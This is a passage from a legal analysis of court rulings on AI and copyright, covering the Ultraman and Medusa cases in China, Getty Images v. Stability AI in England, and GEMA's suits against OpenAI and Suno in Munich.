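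On 25 September 2024 the court awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), including expenses. It ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models, stop offering those models and take effective steps against further infringement. The order makes sense even if the numbers in a LoRA model are not themselves a copy of the pictures, because the model lets other users make copies.

The licensee had also asked the platform to delete all Ultraman material and block related keywords everywhere. The court refused to order full deletion because users might lawfully study or enjoy pictures they had stored without publishing them. Because the court mentioned fair use here, CMS describes the case as the first Chinese judgment to treat the training of generative models as fair use, and Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, read it similarly. Ran and colleagues disagree,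 and their reading is more convincing. The passage they quote concerns users' stored pictures, and they point out that nobody had shown that the platform trained its base model on Ultraman. CMS reports that the court favoured more lenience towards data input and training than towards outputs, but that is not a ruling on what a developer may copy.

The licensee appealed because the court had not also found unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. It held that competition law should not be used to judge the same infringement a second time. It also treated the platform's actions after the lawsuit as a sign that the platform's business was not designed to gain an unfair advantage.

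### Whether the facts explain the difference

Ran and colleagues describe the Guangzhou approach as strict liability. The court found infringement and ordered the company to stop without asking whether the company knew about the pictures or could control them. It considered fault only for damages. In Hangzhou, the platform would not have been liable at all without fault.

If a careful provider's model still generates a picture of Ultraman, the Guangzhou approach requires the provider to prevent it from happening again, though the provider may owe no damages. Under the Hangzhou approach, the provider has done nothing wrong as long as it responds properly once it learns of the picture.

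The facts explain some of the difference. Users of the Hangzhou platform supplied the pictures, trained the add-ons and published them, whereas users of Tab supplied little more than a name. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, attribute the Guangzhou ruling to the system itself generating the pictures in response to prompts. The courts also ruled on different rights, namely reproduction, which depends on who makes a copy, and network dissemination, which depends on who makes it available to the public. These can be different parties, because a platform's servers can generate a picture that only the user decides to publish.

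But the facts do not fully explain why the rulings differ. The Hangzhou platform also generated pictures whenever someone used an Ultraman add-on, and it had adapted the open-source models it offered. Tab had only connected to another company's model, so it could filter prompts and pictures but could not retrain the model. If the Guangzhou court had considered control over the model, Tab would have had a better excuse on that point than the Hangzhou platform.

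Tab would probably have lost under the Hangzhou test too. Ultraman was famous, the site sold memberships and had no complaint channel, and naming him in a prompt was enough to generate his image. Neither defendant was a careful provider, the kind for which the choice of standard matters most.

熊 argues for the fault-based approach by comparing a generative AI platform to a search engine. Both respond to words that users choose, and neither can check every result in advance. Once a particular prompt is known to produce an infringing picture reliably, the provider should have to change the model. The comparison is fair with respect to foresight, but a search engine directs users to pictures that other people have published, while an image generator makes the picture. This difference is a good reason to let a copyright owner obtain an order against the provider without proving fault, as in Guangzhou.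 The Supreme People's Court's 2026 guidance instead made fault the general rule.

### The platform that took enough care

On 3 November 2025, a court in Shanghai's Jinshan district applied a fault-based test and cleared an AI image platform. The case concerned Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user trained a LoRA model on more than twenty images of her from the series, using the platform's own tool, and published it after it passed an automated review. Other users could then generate pictures of Medusa.

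The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), including 30,000 for losses and 20,000 for legal costs, according to a Chinese news report reproduced in OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). This was more than either company paid in the Ultraman cases. The court found that the user had acted for commercial purposes and had infringed the rights of reproduction and network dissemination.

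The court did not find that the user had infringed the right of adaptation. An adaptation must be a new original work, and the court held that the user had not contributed enough creatively for either the add-on or the generated pictures to qualify. This is hard to reconcile with the Guangzhou ruling, in which seven pictures infringed the adaptation right although the only human contribution was a few short prompts. The difference has little practical effect when the same pictures also infringe the reproduction right, but it could matter for a loose variation, which might count as an adaptation without being close enough to count as a copy.

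The platform was not directly liable because it had not selected the images or trained or published the add-on. It was also not at fault. It had warned users about infringement and set up a complaint channel and a review process, according to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, which lists the judgment as effective. When it received the lawsuit, it removed all the Medusa models, updated its keyword filter and passed the complaint on to an overseas platform.

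The Hangzhou platform had also acted once it was sued, but still lost. The outcomes seem to differ because the Shanghai platform already had a working system for complaints and reviews. Its automated review had nonetheless approved the Medusa add-on, so the ruling suggests that a platform can meet its duty of care with reasonable precautions even if they sometimes fail. Ma and colleagues see a consensus that platforms need not screen everything users upload but must take reasonable measures, with more expected of platforms that profit.

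The published accounts give the court's main reasons, but the full judgment was still not public when Li and colleagues wrote in 2026. The judgment could clarify whether the Shanghai platform promoted the Medusa add-on in its anime section. Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in the news report, argued that a platform that opens special sections for particular characters may turn from a technology provider into a content producer. A general anime section is weaker evidence of this than the Hangzhou platform's "IP Works" page. But if the Shanghai platform used its anime section to promote the add-on, it would be difficult to explain why it was less at fault than the Hangzhou platform.

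## Getty Images v. Stability AI in England

In January 2023, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. Getty claimed that AI-generated pictures infringed copyright, but withdrew that claim near the end of the trial in June 2025. The High Court therefore did not rule on the question, unlike the Chinese courts.

In its judgment of 4 November 2025, the court therefore decided two narrower questions: whether the model's weights are an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, and whether Stability infringed Getty's trade marks when the model generated new pictures with Getty's watermark on them. Stability won on the weights and lost in part on the watermarks.

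### The claims Getty dropped

Getty alleged that Stability had taken millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. The judge, Smith (2025), records in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* that Stability admitted using at least some of them. Training involved downloading the pictures and holding temporary copies in the processors' memory, so the main difficulty was where the copying took place. UK copyright covers only acts in the UK, and Stability said that the training had run on rented Amazon servers abroad. Getty eventually accepted that it had no evidence of any training or development in the UK, so Smith no longer needed to decide where the training happened and made no finding about it.

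Getty had also alleged that certain prompts made the model generate copies of Getty's photographs. After Stability blocked those prompts, Getty acknowledged that it had most of what it could have won and dropped the claim. A third claim, over Getty's rights in its picture database, depended on the other two and ended when they did.

The block was probably not Getty's only reason for abandoning the claims. Its side wrote in a letter of 20 June 2025 that the decision reflected "the impact of oral evidence". In December, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, dismissed the abandoned claims because Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions "at vast expense". But she required the order to state how the claims had ended, so that nobody in the UK or elsewhere could suggest that the court had ruled on them. The wording could matter in the United States, where Getty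 has sued Stability's parent company.

### Why the weights were not an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies rather than making them, such as by importing pirated DVDs to sell. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model into the UK or dealt with it in another way the statute lists, such as selling it. Getty also had to prove that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe that it was an infringing copy.

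The statute's definition of "infringing copy" reaches articles made abroad. An article qualifies if someone has imported it into the UK and making it there would have infringed copyright. The rule stops a pirate from pressing the DVDs in another country and shipping them in. Getty applied it to the weights in three steps:

1. Training copied Getty's photographs.
2. If the training had taken place in the UK, making the weights would therefore have infringed copyright.
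3. The weights became an imported infringing copy when a user in the UK downloaded them.

Clifford Chance calls this a clever argument, since it would create liability in the UK for a model trained abroad.

Smith first had to decide whether weights, which are numbers in a file, can be an "article". She held that an article can be intangible, as Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. This fits the rest of the statute, which treats storing a work electronically as a way of copying it. If only physical objects counted, the rule would prohibit importing a pirated film on a disc but not supplying the same film as a download.

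Getty lost on the next question, whether the model was an infringing copy. Smith held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that the model's weights are not a copy and do not store one. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training. In her view, the copying of photographs during training did not make the weights an infringing copy.

The dispute is over whether an article counts as an infringing copy because of how it was made or because of what it contains. Suppose a novelist illegally photocopies a shelf of thrillers, studies them and writes a new one. The photocopies infringe, but few people would call the new novel an infringing copy of the others. On Smith's reading, the weights are like the novel. Getty can answer that the definition depends only on whether making the article would have infringed, and that a training program computes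 the weights directly from the copied pictures, with no author in between. Smith's reading fits the word "copy" better, but it allows a developer to train abroad on British photographs and then supply the weights in Britain without infringing. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that this could discourage companies from training models in the UK.

Her factual finding is also narrower than it sounds, because Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs and, according to Clifford Chance, the court recorded no evidence that the model had memorised any particular work. The two technical experts nevertheless agreed that models like Stable Diffusion can memorise images, and cited a study that found memorisation of images repeated between 200 and 3,000 times. A claimant who could make a model reproduce one of its photographs would be in a much better position than Getty was. A Munich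 court has already found, in GEMA v. OpenAI, that a model's weights can contain a copy of a work.

### How the watermarks got into the pictures

Every picture on Getty's websites carries a watermark, a grey band with the name Getty Images or iStock, another Getty brand. Customers who pay for a licence receive a copy without it. Stable Diffusion was trained on many different pictures with this watermark, and sometimes reproduced it, often garbled, in new pictures. The experts attributed this to memorisation. That is consistent with the ruling on the weights, because the model had memorised the watermark but not the photographs beneath it.

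Getty had to show that each version of the model had put each brand's watermark on at least one picture in the UK. Getty could not rely on one version's outputs to prove its case against another, because the versions had trained on different data with different filters.

Getty's lawyers ran experiments with Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They used captions from Getty's pictures as prompts, some reworded by ChatGPT, and wrote other prompts with phrases such as "news photo" and "vector art". Every version of Stable Diffusion they tested from 1.2 to 2.1 produced watermarks. About 2,600 attempts with two later versions, XL and 1.6, produced none, but separate experiments produced one watermarked picture from XL and three from 1.6.

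These results prove that the model can produce watermarks, but they are weak evidence of how often users see them. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, likened the experiments to an "adversarial attack", in which researchers search for prompts that make a model produce unwanted outputs. Farid accepted that Getty's captions had probably made watermarks more likely. The solicitor who wrote many of the prompts said that her only aim was to get watermarks, even if the picture was ugly.

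Pictures made by ordinary users were better evidence. One person asked version 2.1 for a "photo of two girls hugging" and got an image with a Getty watermark. Another asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported that half the results carried something like Getty's watermark. In August 2022 a prompt for "vector art" of a factory produced an image with an iStock watermark, which Smith attributed to one of the first versions, 1.1 to 1.4. Nobody could show that these users were in the UK, but Smith saw no reason to think that the model works differently there.

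The only picture Getty attributed to an XL user actually came from inside Stability, before the model's release. It appeared in a staff chat where someone asked whether it was prudent to launch a new model "that produces Getty watermarks" and others discussed cleaning the training data. The picture therefore proved nothing about the released version, but the chat shows that Stability knew about the problem and had a way to reduce it.

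Getty succeeded only on the older versions 1.x and 2.x, according to the law firm CMS's update *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The finding concerns the iStock marks and, for version 2.1, the Getty Images marks, according to CMS's case summary *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Smith did not decide a related claim for passing off, the English law against misrepresenting one's goods or services as someone else's.

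### The argument that the user was responsible

Stability argued that a watermarked picture results from the user's actions and is not a commercial statement by Stability. It also argued that watermarks appear only through the user's "wilful contrivance". Smith necessarily rejected the first argument with respect to the older versions when she found Stability liable. The hugging girls and the temple garden are good evidence against the second argument.

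The facts made it hard to blame the user. In 2023 Getty had agreed not to rely on any prompt that contained its brand names, so the case concerned watermarks that nobody had requested. The user who asked for a temple garden entered "text" as a negative prompt, and a faint watermark still appeared. Another user said that a negative prompt usually worked, but people would need to know about the problem to use one. In the Guangzhou case, by contrast, the user had asked for Ultraman by name.

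The people training the model had much more control. They could remove watermarked pictures from the data, and they tried to do so from version 1.2 onwards. That version's filter excluded pictures that software judged more than 50% likely to carry a watermark, but evidently enough watermarked pictures remained for the model to learn the design. Although both experts agreed that no filter is perfect, the near absence of watermarks in images from XL and 1.6 suggests that better filtering worked.

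Stability asked for permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, and Smith refused. Two of its three main grounds attacked her findings about use in the UK. The third concerned how the average consumer sees a watermark. Stability argued that a watermark is partly meant to make a picture unusable, so a user who throws the picture away is not treating the watermark as a brand. Smith agreed that most users would discard such a picture, but said they could still treat the watermark as a brand.

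### A hosted service and a download of the same model

Stability was responsible for version 1.x when users ran it on Stability's computers, through its website DreamStudio or a programming interface. It was not responsible for copies that users ran on their own computers after downloading the weights from the pages of CompVis, a research group at a Munich university. Both options were available in August 2022.

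Getty argued that Stability was also responsible for the downloads. Stability had supplied the computing power, announced the release and linked to the CompVis pages, and its chief executive had written in a chat that "we will be releasing stable diffusion". Smith read this message as describing a collaboration. The licence named two researchers as copyright owners, and she considered the links only information about where to find the files. Under English law, a company is not directly liable for helping with an infringement, or even for commissioning it. Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers, so a claimant who made that argument might do better on similar facts.

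The method of access had the opposite effect on the copyright claim, because Getty's importation theory depended on someone downloading the model weights into the UK. When a user generates a picture with DreamStudio, the model stays on a server abroad and only the picture reaches the user.

| How UK users reached the model | Trade marks | Secondary copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.x, hosted by Stability abroad | Stability responsible | No download, so no import on Getty's theory |
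| Version 1.x, downloaded from CompVis | Stability not directly liable | Stability not directly liable |
| Version 2.x, downloaded from Stability's own pages | Stability responsible for the release | Claim failed because the weights were not a copy |

A company that keeps its model's weights on foreign servers therefore avoids the import rule, but can still be liable for what its service generates. Stability did this with version 1.6, whose weights it never published.

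### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She called this a novel question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and said the answer could affect software in general. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December, so the High Court's ruling still stands.

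Mills & Reeve expects the appeal to address whether an infringing copy must be an actual copy, and whether Smith was right that Stable Diffusion contains none. Tobitt (2025) reports in the trade publication Press Gazette that Getty argues no actual copy is necessary. This argument is more promising than challenging Smith's finding, because Getty would struggle to prove on appeal that the model stores its photographs after declining to say so at trial.

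If Getty wins, companies that release weights for download in the UK could be liable for training done abroad, provided they knew or had reason to believe the weights were infringing copies. Hosted services would be much less affected, since their users import nothing. That difference would give developers a reason to keep their weights private. Even a complete victory would not revive the claims Getty dropped.

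### When blocking prompts ends a claim

Getty dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked a list of prompts, which removed most of Getty's reason to continue. The court therefore never decided whether the user or the provider makes the copy when a hosted model reproduces a photograph. Whether an AI provider can be liable for "authorising" a user's infringement also remains open.

Getty's decision was sensible because a court order would mainly have required Stability to stop, and it already had. Damages would probably have been small, since Getty's own side had generated outputs for the case and lost no customers as a result. But the block did not show that the model could no longer copy. In the watermark experiments, reworded captions often worked as well as the originals, so a block on exact prompts might fail if someone rephrased them. It also would not affect weights that people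 had already downloaded.

This approach disadvantages people with fewer resources than Getty. A photographer who suspects that a model can reproduce one of her pictures must find a prompt that makes it do so, and the provider can then block that prompt. The block protects her picture, at least on the hosted service, but she gets no ruling that other photographers could cite. A provider that expects this has good reason to respond quickly to complaints, but less reason to look for memorised pictures before anyone complains.

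Fixing the problem does not automatically end a lawsuit, however. Stability had retired all the relevant models by December 2025 and gave a voluntary undertaking, but Getty had maintained its trade mark claim and won a ruling on what the old versions had done. The Chinese courts also ruled in the Ultraman cases after both companies had begun to block the character. An English claimant who wants a ruling on outputs would therefore benefit from evidence of past copying by real users, since a later block cannot undo the loss already caused.

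## GEMA v. OpenAI and GEMA v. Suno in Munich

GEMA, the society that licenses music in Germany for songwriters and publishers, has twice won a ruling on whether a provider is liable for copied outputs, the question that Getty dropped. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT returned. On 31 July 2026, the same chamber held Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, liable for copying melodies.

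In both cases the court found that the model's weights contained copies of the works. It also held the company responsible for the outputs, although GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the prompts.

### Nine lyrics and a riddle

The first case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on all nine.

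The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), reproduces the prompts. GEMA's lawyers named a song and asked the chatbot for its lyrics or its chorus, then for the first and second verses. The chatbot ran no web search, so it could not have retrieved the lyrics online.

The chatbot reproduced five of the lyrics at such length that the court had no doubt about the copying. It reproduced only parts of the other four. Asked for "36 Grad", it gave the 25-word chorus correctly and then invented a verse. It reproduced only 15 words of "Männer", along with invented lines.

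The court inferred that the models had memorised all nine lyrics because the lyrics were in the training data, the models reproduced them in response to simple questions, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The last reason is stronger for some songs than for others. The output for "Über den Wolken" contained the whole first verse and chorus, well over the researchers' usual minimum of about 37 words. The output for "Männer" contained only 15 words of the lyrics, from four lines that all start with the same word. However, GEMA had filed further outputs for every song.

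OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, and demonstrated how a user can do that. It gave the chatbot a riddle of 13 tasks with one-word answers, such as another word for "without breath" and the result of six times six. Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court agreed that users can steer a model this way, but found GEMA's questions nothing like the riddle because they supplied only a title, while the riddle's clues supplied every word.

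OpenAI's argument was stronger for the custom chatbots that GEMA used in some of the tests. GEMA's lawyers had instructed them to act as experts who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. Such an instruction goes beyond a plain question, and the court's reasoning on provocation deals only with the questions. But GEMA also used the ordinary chatbot, so the instruction cannot explain all the results.

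### Why the weights counted as a copy

Under German law, any physical fixation of a work is a copy if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, even if that requires a device. A vinyl record qualifies, even though it needs a player. OpenAI argued that its models contain nothing comparable. It said that every earlier technology had left an identifiable set of data that represented the work, whereas its models' weights reflect relationships learnt from all the training text together. It also argued that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt.

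For the court, it was enough that the models could generate the lyrics in recognisable form and that a user could read them on a screen by asking a chatbot a simple question, so it did not think it had to settle how memorisation works. Similarly, an MP3 file is a copy even though it discards part of the sound, as is a progressively stored JPEG, which scatters the picture's information across the file.

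Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, objects to describing this as storage. He argues that copyright gives authors control over reproduction, not memorisation, and he would look only at whether the model outputs the work. The English court found no stored works in the Getty case, but Taylor Wessing (2025) attributes the different outcome mainly to the evidence.

The objection matters in practice because, if only outputs count, a provider can comply by filtering them. Guadamuz expects OpenAI simply to restrict the nine songs. But the court also prohibited OpenAI from keeping the lyrics in its models, and filtering outputs doesn't remove the lyrics from the models. OpenAI told the court that nobody yet knows how to remove a particular text from a trained model. The court replied that OpenAI could take a licence or train a new model, which OpenAI said takes six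 months.

### The text and data mining exception

EU copyright law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Germany's version is section 44b of its Copyright Act, which covers lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved this use. Authors receive no payment for it.

Following an earlier Hamburg ruling about a training dataset, the court distinguished three phases: assembling the training material, training the model on it, and letting users prompt the model. The exception covers copies made in the first phase, for example when the developer converts web pages into a machine-readable format. Training also needs no permission if the model takes only information from the works, such as grammar or which words tend to occur together, but OpenAI's models had taken in the lyrics themselves.

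OpenAI argued that the EU legislature had AI training in mind when it wrote the text and data mining exception, so the exception must cover any copies that remain in the model after training. The court agreed that the legislature had training in mind but held that the exception does not cover those copies, because it permits copies made for analysis and copies in a finished model serve no further analysis. OpenAI had also insisted that memorisation was unintended, which made it hard to claim that the copies were made for analysis.

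The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy. The legislature had not required payment to authors because analysis does them little harm, whereas a model that can reproduce a song interferes with the song's exploitation. The developer alone also creates the risk of memorisation, and extending the exception would have shifted that risk to the songwriter.

Guadamuz approves of this distinction between analysis and memorisation. He also reports that the court accepted GEMA's reservation of rights, but the passages he describes set out GEMA's arguments. The court did not need to rule on the reservation once it found that the exception did not cover the copies in the models.

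The court said that the exception does not cover training on protected works if the state of the art cannot prevent memorisation, which could affect far more than the nine songs at issue. Guadamuz objects that the court seems to assume that models always memorise. The court's statement is conditional, but the condition may already be met, because the court treated it as undisputed that researchers have no complete method of keeping training text out of outputs. A developer whose model had memorised nothing could still argue that it had prevented memorisation well enough. The court repeated the statement in the Suno case, where it also acknowledged that not all models memorise their training data.

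Suno also lost on a second ground. It had taken its recordings from YouTube by bypassing the "rolling cipher", which hides the address of each media file behind a frequently changing URL. Conventus Law explains that the court held Suno had no lawful access, because YouTube let people listen to the songs but tried to stop them from downloading them. The court also rejected Suno's argument that complying with the EU AI Act was sufficient. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which the court saw as a way to help rightsholders enforce their rights, not as a substitute for a licence.

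### Why OpenAI and not the user made the copy

ChatGPT's answers created copies in the memory of the user's device and in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI argued that the user had made these copies by entering the prompt. German courts ask who technically made a copy, and they borrow the idea of control over the act from criminal law. The Munich court found that the user's prompt merely triggered the process and that OpenAI had control because it ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics and was responsible for their design.

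OpenAI compared its position to that of more neutral services. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats the user of an internet radio recorder as the person who makes the recording, since the service only provides the equipment. But OpenAI's model already contained the lyrics, while such a recorder contains no music until the user chooses a broadcast.

The court also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, because anyone with an internet connection could retrieve them at any time. OpenAI asked the court to apply the more lenient criteria for platforms. The court replied that those criteria exist to extend liability to companies that only help with someone else's infringement, so a company that infringes directly cannot use them to avoid liability.

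Guadamuz strongly disagrees with holding OpenAI responsible, but he does not explain why. The best argument for his objection is probably that a request for the lyrics of "Atemlos" has only one correct answer. The user knows exactly which work the model should copy, so the prompt is open-ended only in that it contains none of the lyrics. The court considered the lack of lyrics in the prompt decisive, with good reason, because a user who knows only the title cannot supply them, and the model can produce them only if it has memorised them.

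CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* warns that users who publish an output without checking it could still face claims themselves, even if a simple prompt produced it.

### What GEMA won, and the claim it lost

The court prohibited further copying under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and held it liable for damages still to be calculated.

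Damages require fault, and the court found OpenAI at least negligent. In 2021, researchers had extracted more than 600 passages of training text from the older model GPT-2. OpenAI had helped them confirm the matches, and one of the researchers worked there. The court did not accept the unsettled law as an excuse, because a careful company would have considered that it might lose. It also refused OpenAI the six months it wanted for adjusting its service, because GEMA had sent a formal warning a year earlier, which left enough time to train a new model.

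The court rejected GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. For two songs, the chatbot had named the band, not the lyricists. For the others, the court held that personality rights protect people from being credited with someone else's work, whereas these lyrics were altered versions of the songwriters' own. The false credit also affected only their professional lives, and not seriously enough to violate their rights. This leaves songwriters with limited protection if a chatbot attributes offensive lines to them, though the court left room for claims where the effects are severe, such as stigmatisation.

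OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and no decision appears to have been reported. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the ruling as under appeal in August. The EU's highest court has not yet considered the case. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the Regional Court judges saw no need to consult it because they thought the law on copying was clear and the exception plainly did not apply.

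### Six melodies and 338 prompts

In the case against Suno, GEMA sued over the music, but not the lyrics, of five songs and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno admitted training on recordings of all six works.

Suno's users can enter lyrics, a style and a title, and the model composes and performs the music. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, a style and the original title, and repeated each prompt unchanged. According to LG München I (2026), they entered 338 prompts in all. Suno returns two recordings for each prompt, which would make 676.

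| Work | Style entered | Identical prompts | Recordings at two per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | 8 |

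GEMA submitted one recording of each work as evidence. It told the court that it had picked the most striking recordings and that others infringed too.

The judges listened to the originals and the outputs in court and compared them note by note. They refused to appoint a musicologist because the legal test depends on an average listener, and they considered themselves average listeners. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that one output had a minor sixth where the original had a major sixth, and that the court found the original still recognizable despite such small changes.

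The court then asked where the melodies had come from. GEMA's prompts contained no melody, harmony or rhythm, but Suno argued that the syllables and stresses of the lyrics dictated the rhythm and melodic contour. The court accepted that a stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but a composer can still set the same words to entirely different music. "Amazing Grace", for example, can be sung to the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun". The court concluded that if the model returned the original melody, it must have memorised it.

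On this reasoning, one matching output per work was enough, because a song the model has not memorised should not come out even once. Failed attempts to reproduce the song do not weaken the evidence from a successful one. The court refused to consult a technical expert because, in its view, Suno had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation.

### How much 176 attempts prove

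Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying for months. The court correctly held that repeating a prompt does not steer the output, because the prompt, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same each time.

Repetition does give coincidence more opportunities. If a single recording has a probability *q* of matching the melody by accident, the probability of at least one match in *n* recordings is:

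$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q*, the chance that one recording matches by accident, is one in a million, the chance of an accidental match among 352 recordings is about one in 2,800. If a looser resemblance counts as a match and *q* is one in a thousand, that chance rises to about 30%. The argument from a single output therefore depends on how close the match is, and GEMA had chosen the closest it could find. The argument is strongest for "Mambo No. 5", which took only four prompts.

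A fairly simple control, of the kind used to study memorised books, would be to enter the lyrics, styles and titles of songs released after Suno finished training. If the model never produced those songs' melodies, lyrics alone would not explain the matches in GEMA's evidence. Suno was in the best position to run this test, and an appeal court might want to see it.

GEMA did lose one of its claims because of the number of attempts. The right of making available applies when people can access a work at a time of their choosing, and the court held that they cannot if a match may take up to 176 prompts. Suno's free tier allows ten songs a day, so a free user who needed all 352 recordings would need more than a month. GEMA might have avoided this result by filing the other matches it said it had.

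The court instead found that Suno had infringed a more general right of communication to the public. It reasoned that a service with 2.2 million visitors in a month reaches a public even if only one in 176 prompts leads to a match. This calculation favors GEMA too much, since the risk applies only to visitors who enter the lyrics of "Atemlos", not to everyone who asks for a birthday song. But users do enter existing lyrics. GEMA pointed to numerous forum posts about it, and the court referred to public tutorials on generating cover versions.

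### Lossy storage and limited capacity

Suno also denied that its model could contain the songs. Before training, its software cut each recording into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and encoded features such as volume and timbre as numbers, deliberately discarding detail. Suno said the weights could not hold even 1% of the training data, and that nobody had explained why they would have retained these six songs.

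The capacity argument is weak. Suno had trained on millions of recordings, and even 1% of one million is 10,000. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six works, not everything. It also pointed to research linking memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data, which would explain why a model retains hits.

The loss of detail is a more serious problem. The OpenAI judgment had described the lyrics as taken over completely, which cannot be true of a recording whose detail Suno had discarded. The court relaxed its standard, so a model now memorises a work if its weights contain at least part of the content, beyond the usual patterns. Which part they contain matters more than how much. Since GEMA was claiming compositions, not recordings, the melody was enough. A singer or record company claiming the sound of the recording would have a harder case.

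Finally, Suno objected that a copy must be stable and retrievable. An MP3 player plays a file the same way every time, whereas Suno's generator usually produced something else. The court held that copyright does not require repeatable playback, and that someone with full access to the weights could retrieve the works anyway. The comparison with an MP3 is still strained, because an MP3 exists to play back one recording, while Suno's model can generate many songs that don't infringe anyone's rights.

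However, much of the variation arises after the model has calculated the probabilities, when the software uses them to pick an output at random. A melody that appears in one of 352 recordings has a probability of roughly 0.3%, above the 0.1% threshold in the study of memorised books.

### Why Suno was not a host

Suno argued that its songs were user-generated content and therefore fell under the EU's hosting exemption, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. The court rejected this because the exemption covers only other people's information and requires the service to play a passive role. Suno offered the model and the application together, and the model created the music in response to prompts that did not specify the music, so the court treated the outputs as Suno's own content.

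Users contributed something, since they could enter lyrics and choose the style. If a user pastes in protected lyrics and Suno's model sings them to a new tune, the user supplied the words, and the exemption looks more plausible for the lyrics. But GEMA's claim concerned only the music.

Suno also runs a service on which users publish their songs. GEMA did not challenge that service, so the court did not have to decide whether Suno counts as a host for a song once a user publishes it. On the court's reasoning, Suno would struggle to qualify as a host there too, because its own model generated the music. A rival site that only accepted uploads of finished Suno songs would have a much stronger claim to be a host.

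### American law in a Munich court

Suno had trained its model in the United States. In the Getty case, training abroad put the copying beyond the English court's reach, but the Munich court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States.

The court based its jurisdiction on a rule for collecting societies. If someone infringes in several places, a society may bring all its claims before one of the courts responsible for them. When the German government proposed the rule in 1962, its example was a promoter who travels from town to town and infringes in each. Suno argued that the rule only chooses between German courts. The court read the rule as also covering infringements abroad, as long as at least one infringement took place in Germany.

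The case had a connection to Germany because Suno's model was stored on servers there to give local users quick responses. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that only collecting societies can use the route GEMA took, so a songwriter suing alone could not. It is also uncertain whether American courts would enforce the order.

Under EU rules, the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection governs a copyright claim, so the court applied US law to the training that took place in the United States. It found that Suno's downloads, conversions and backups were copies under that law, but left open whether the model's weights are copies too.

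Suno relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, and the Munich court found that none favoured Suno:

- **Purpose.** A model that regenerates the songs it was trained on has not transformed them. The use was commercial, and Suno had circumvented YouTube's protection.
- **Nature of the work.** Songs are creative works, and Suno had used their expression, not merely facts or ideas.
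- **Amount.** Suno copied the songs whole, and parts of them reached the public through the outputs.
- **Market effect.** Similar songs, available free of charge, can replace the originals. Suno had to disprove this harm and did not.

The court distinguished two American rulings in favour of developers, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, because the outputs in those cases had contained no comparable copies. Much of its fair use analysis therefore depends on six recordings that GEMA had selected, though its finding that Suno broke YouTube's protection does not. Suno disputed that finding, arguing that YouTube's cipher controls copying, not access, and that the American statute prohibits circumventing only access controls. An American court could well disagree on this point, and the Munich ruling would not bind it.

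According to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026), the court again held the provider liable for damages, but the amount had not yet been set. CMS lists the judgment as not yet final.

### When the user steers the model

The court held Suno directly liable because its model had memorised the songs and returned them in response to open-ended prompts. Conventus Law infers that direct liability requires both conditions. On that reading, if a model copies only when a user steers it, the provider would be an intermediary, and a claimant would have to prove separately that the provider played a central role and acted intentionally.

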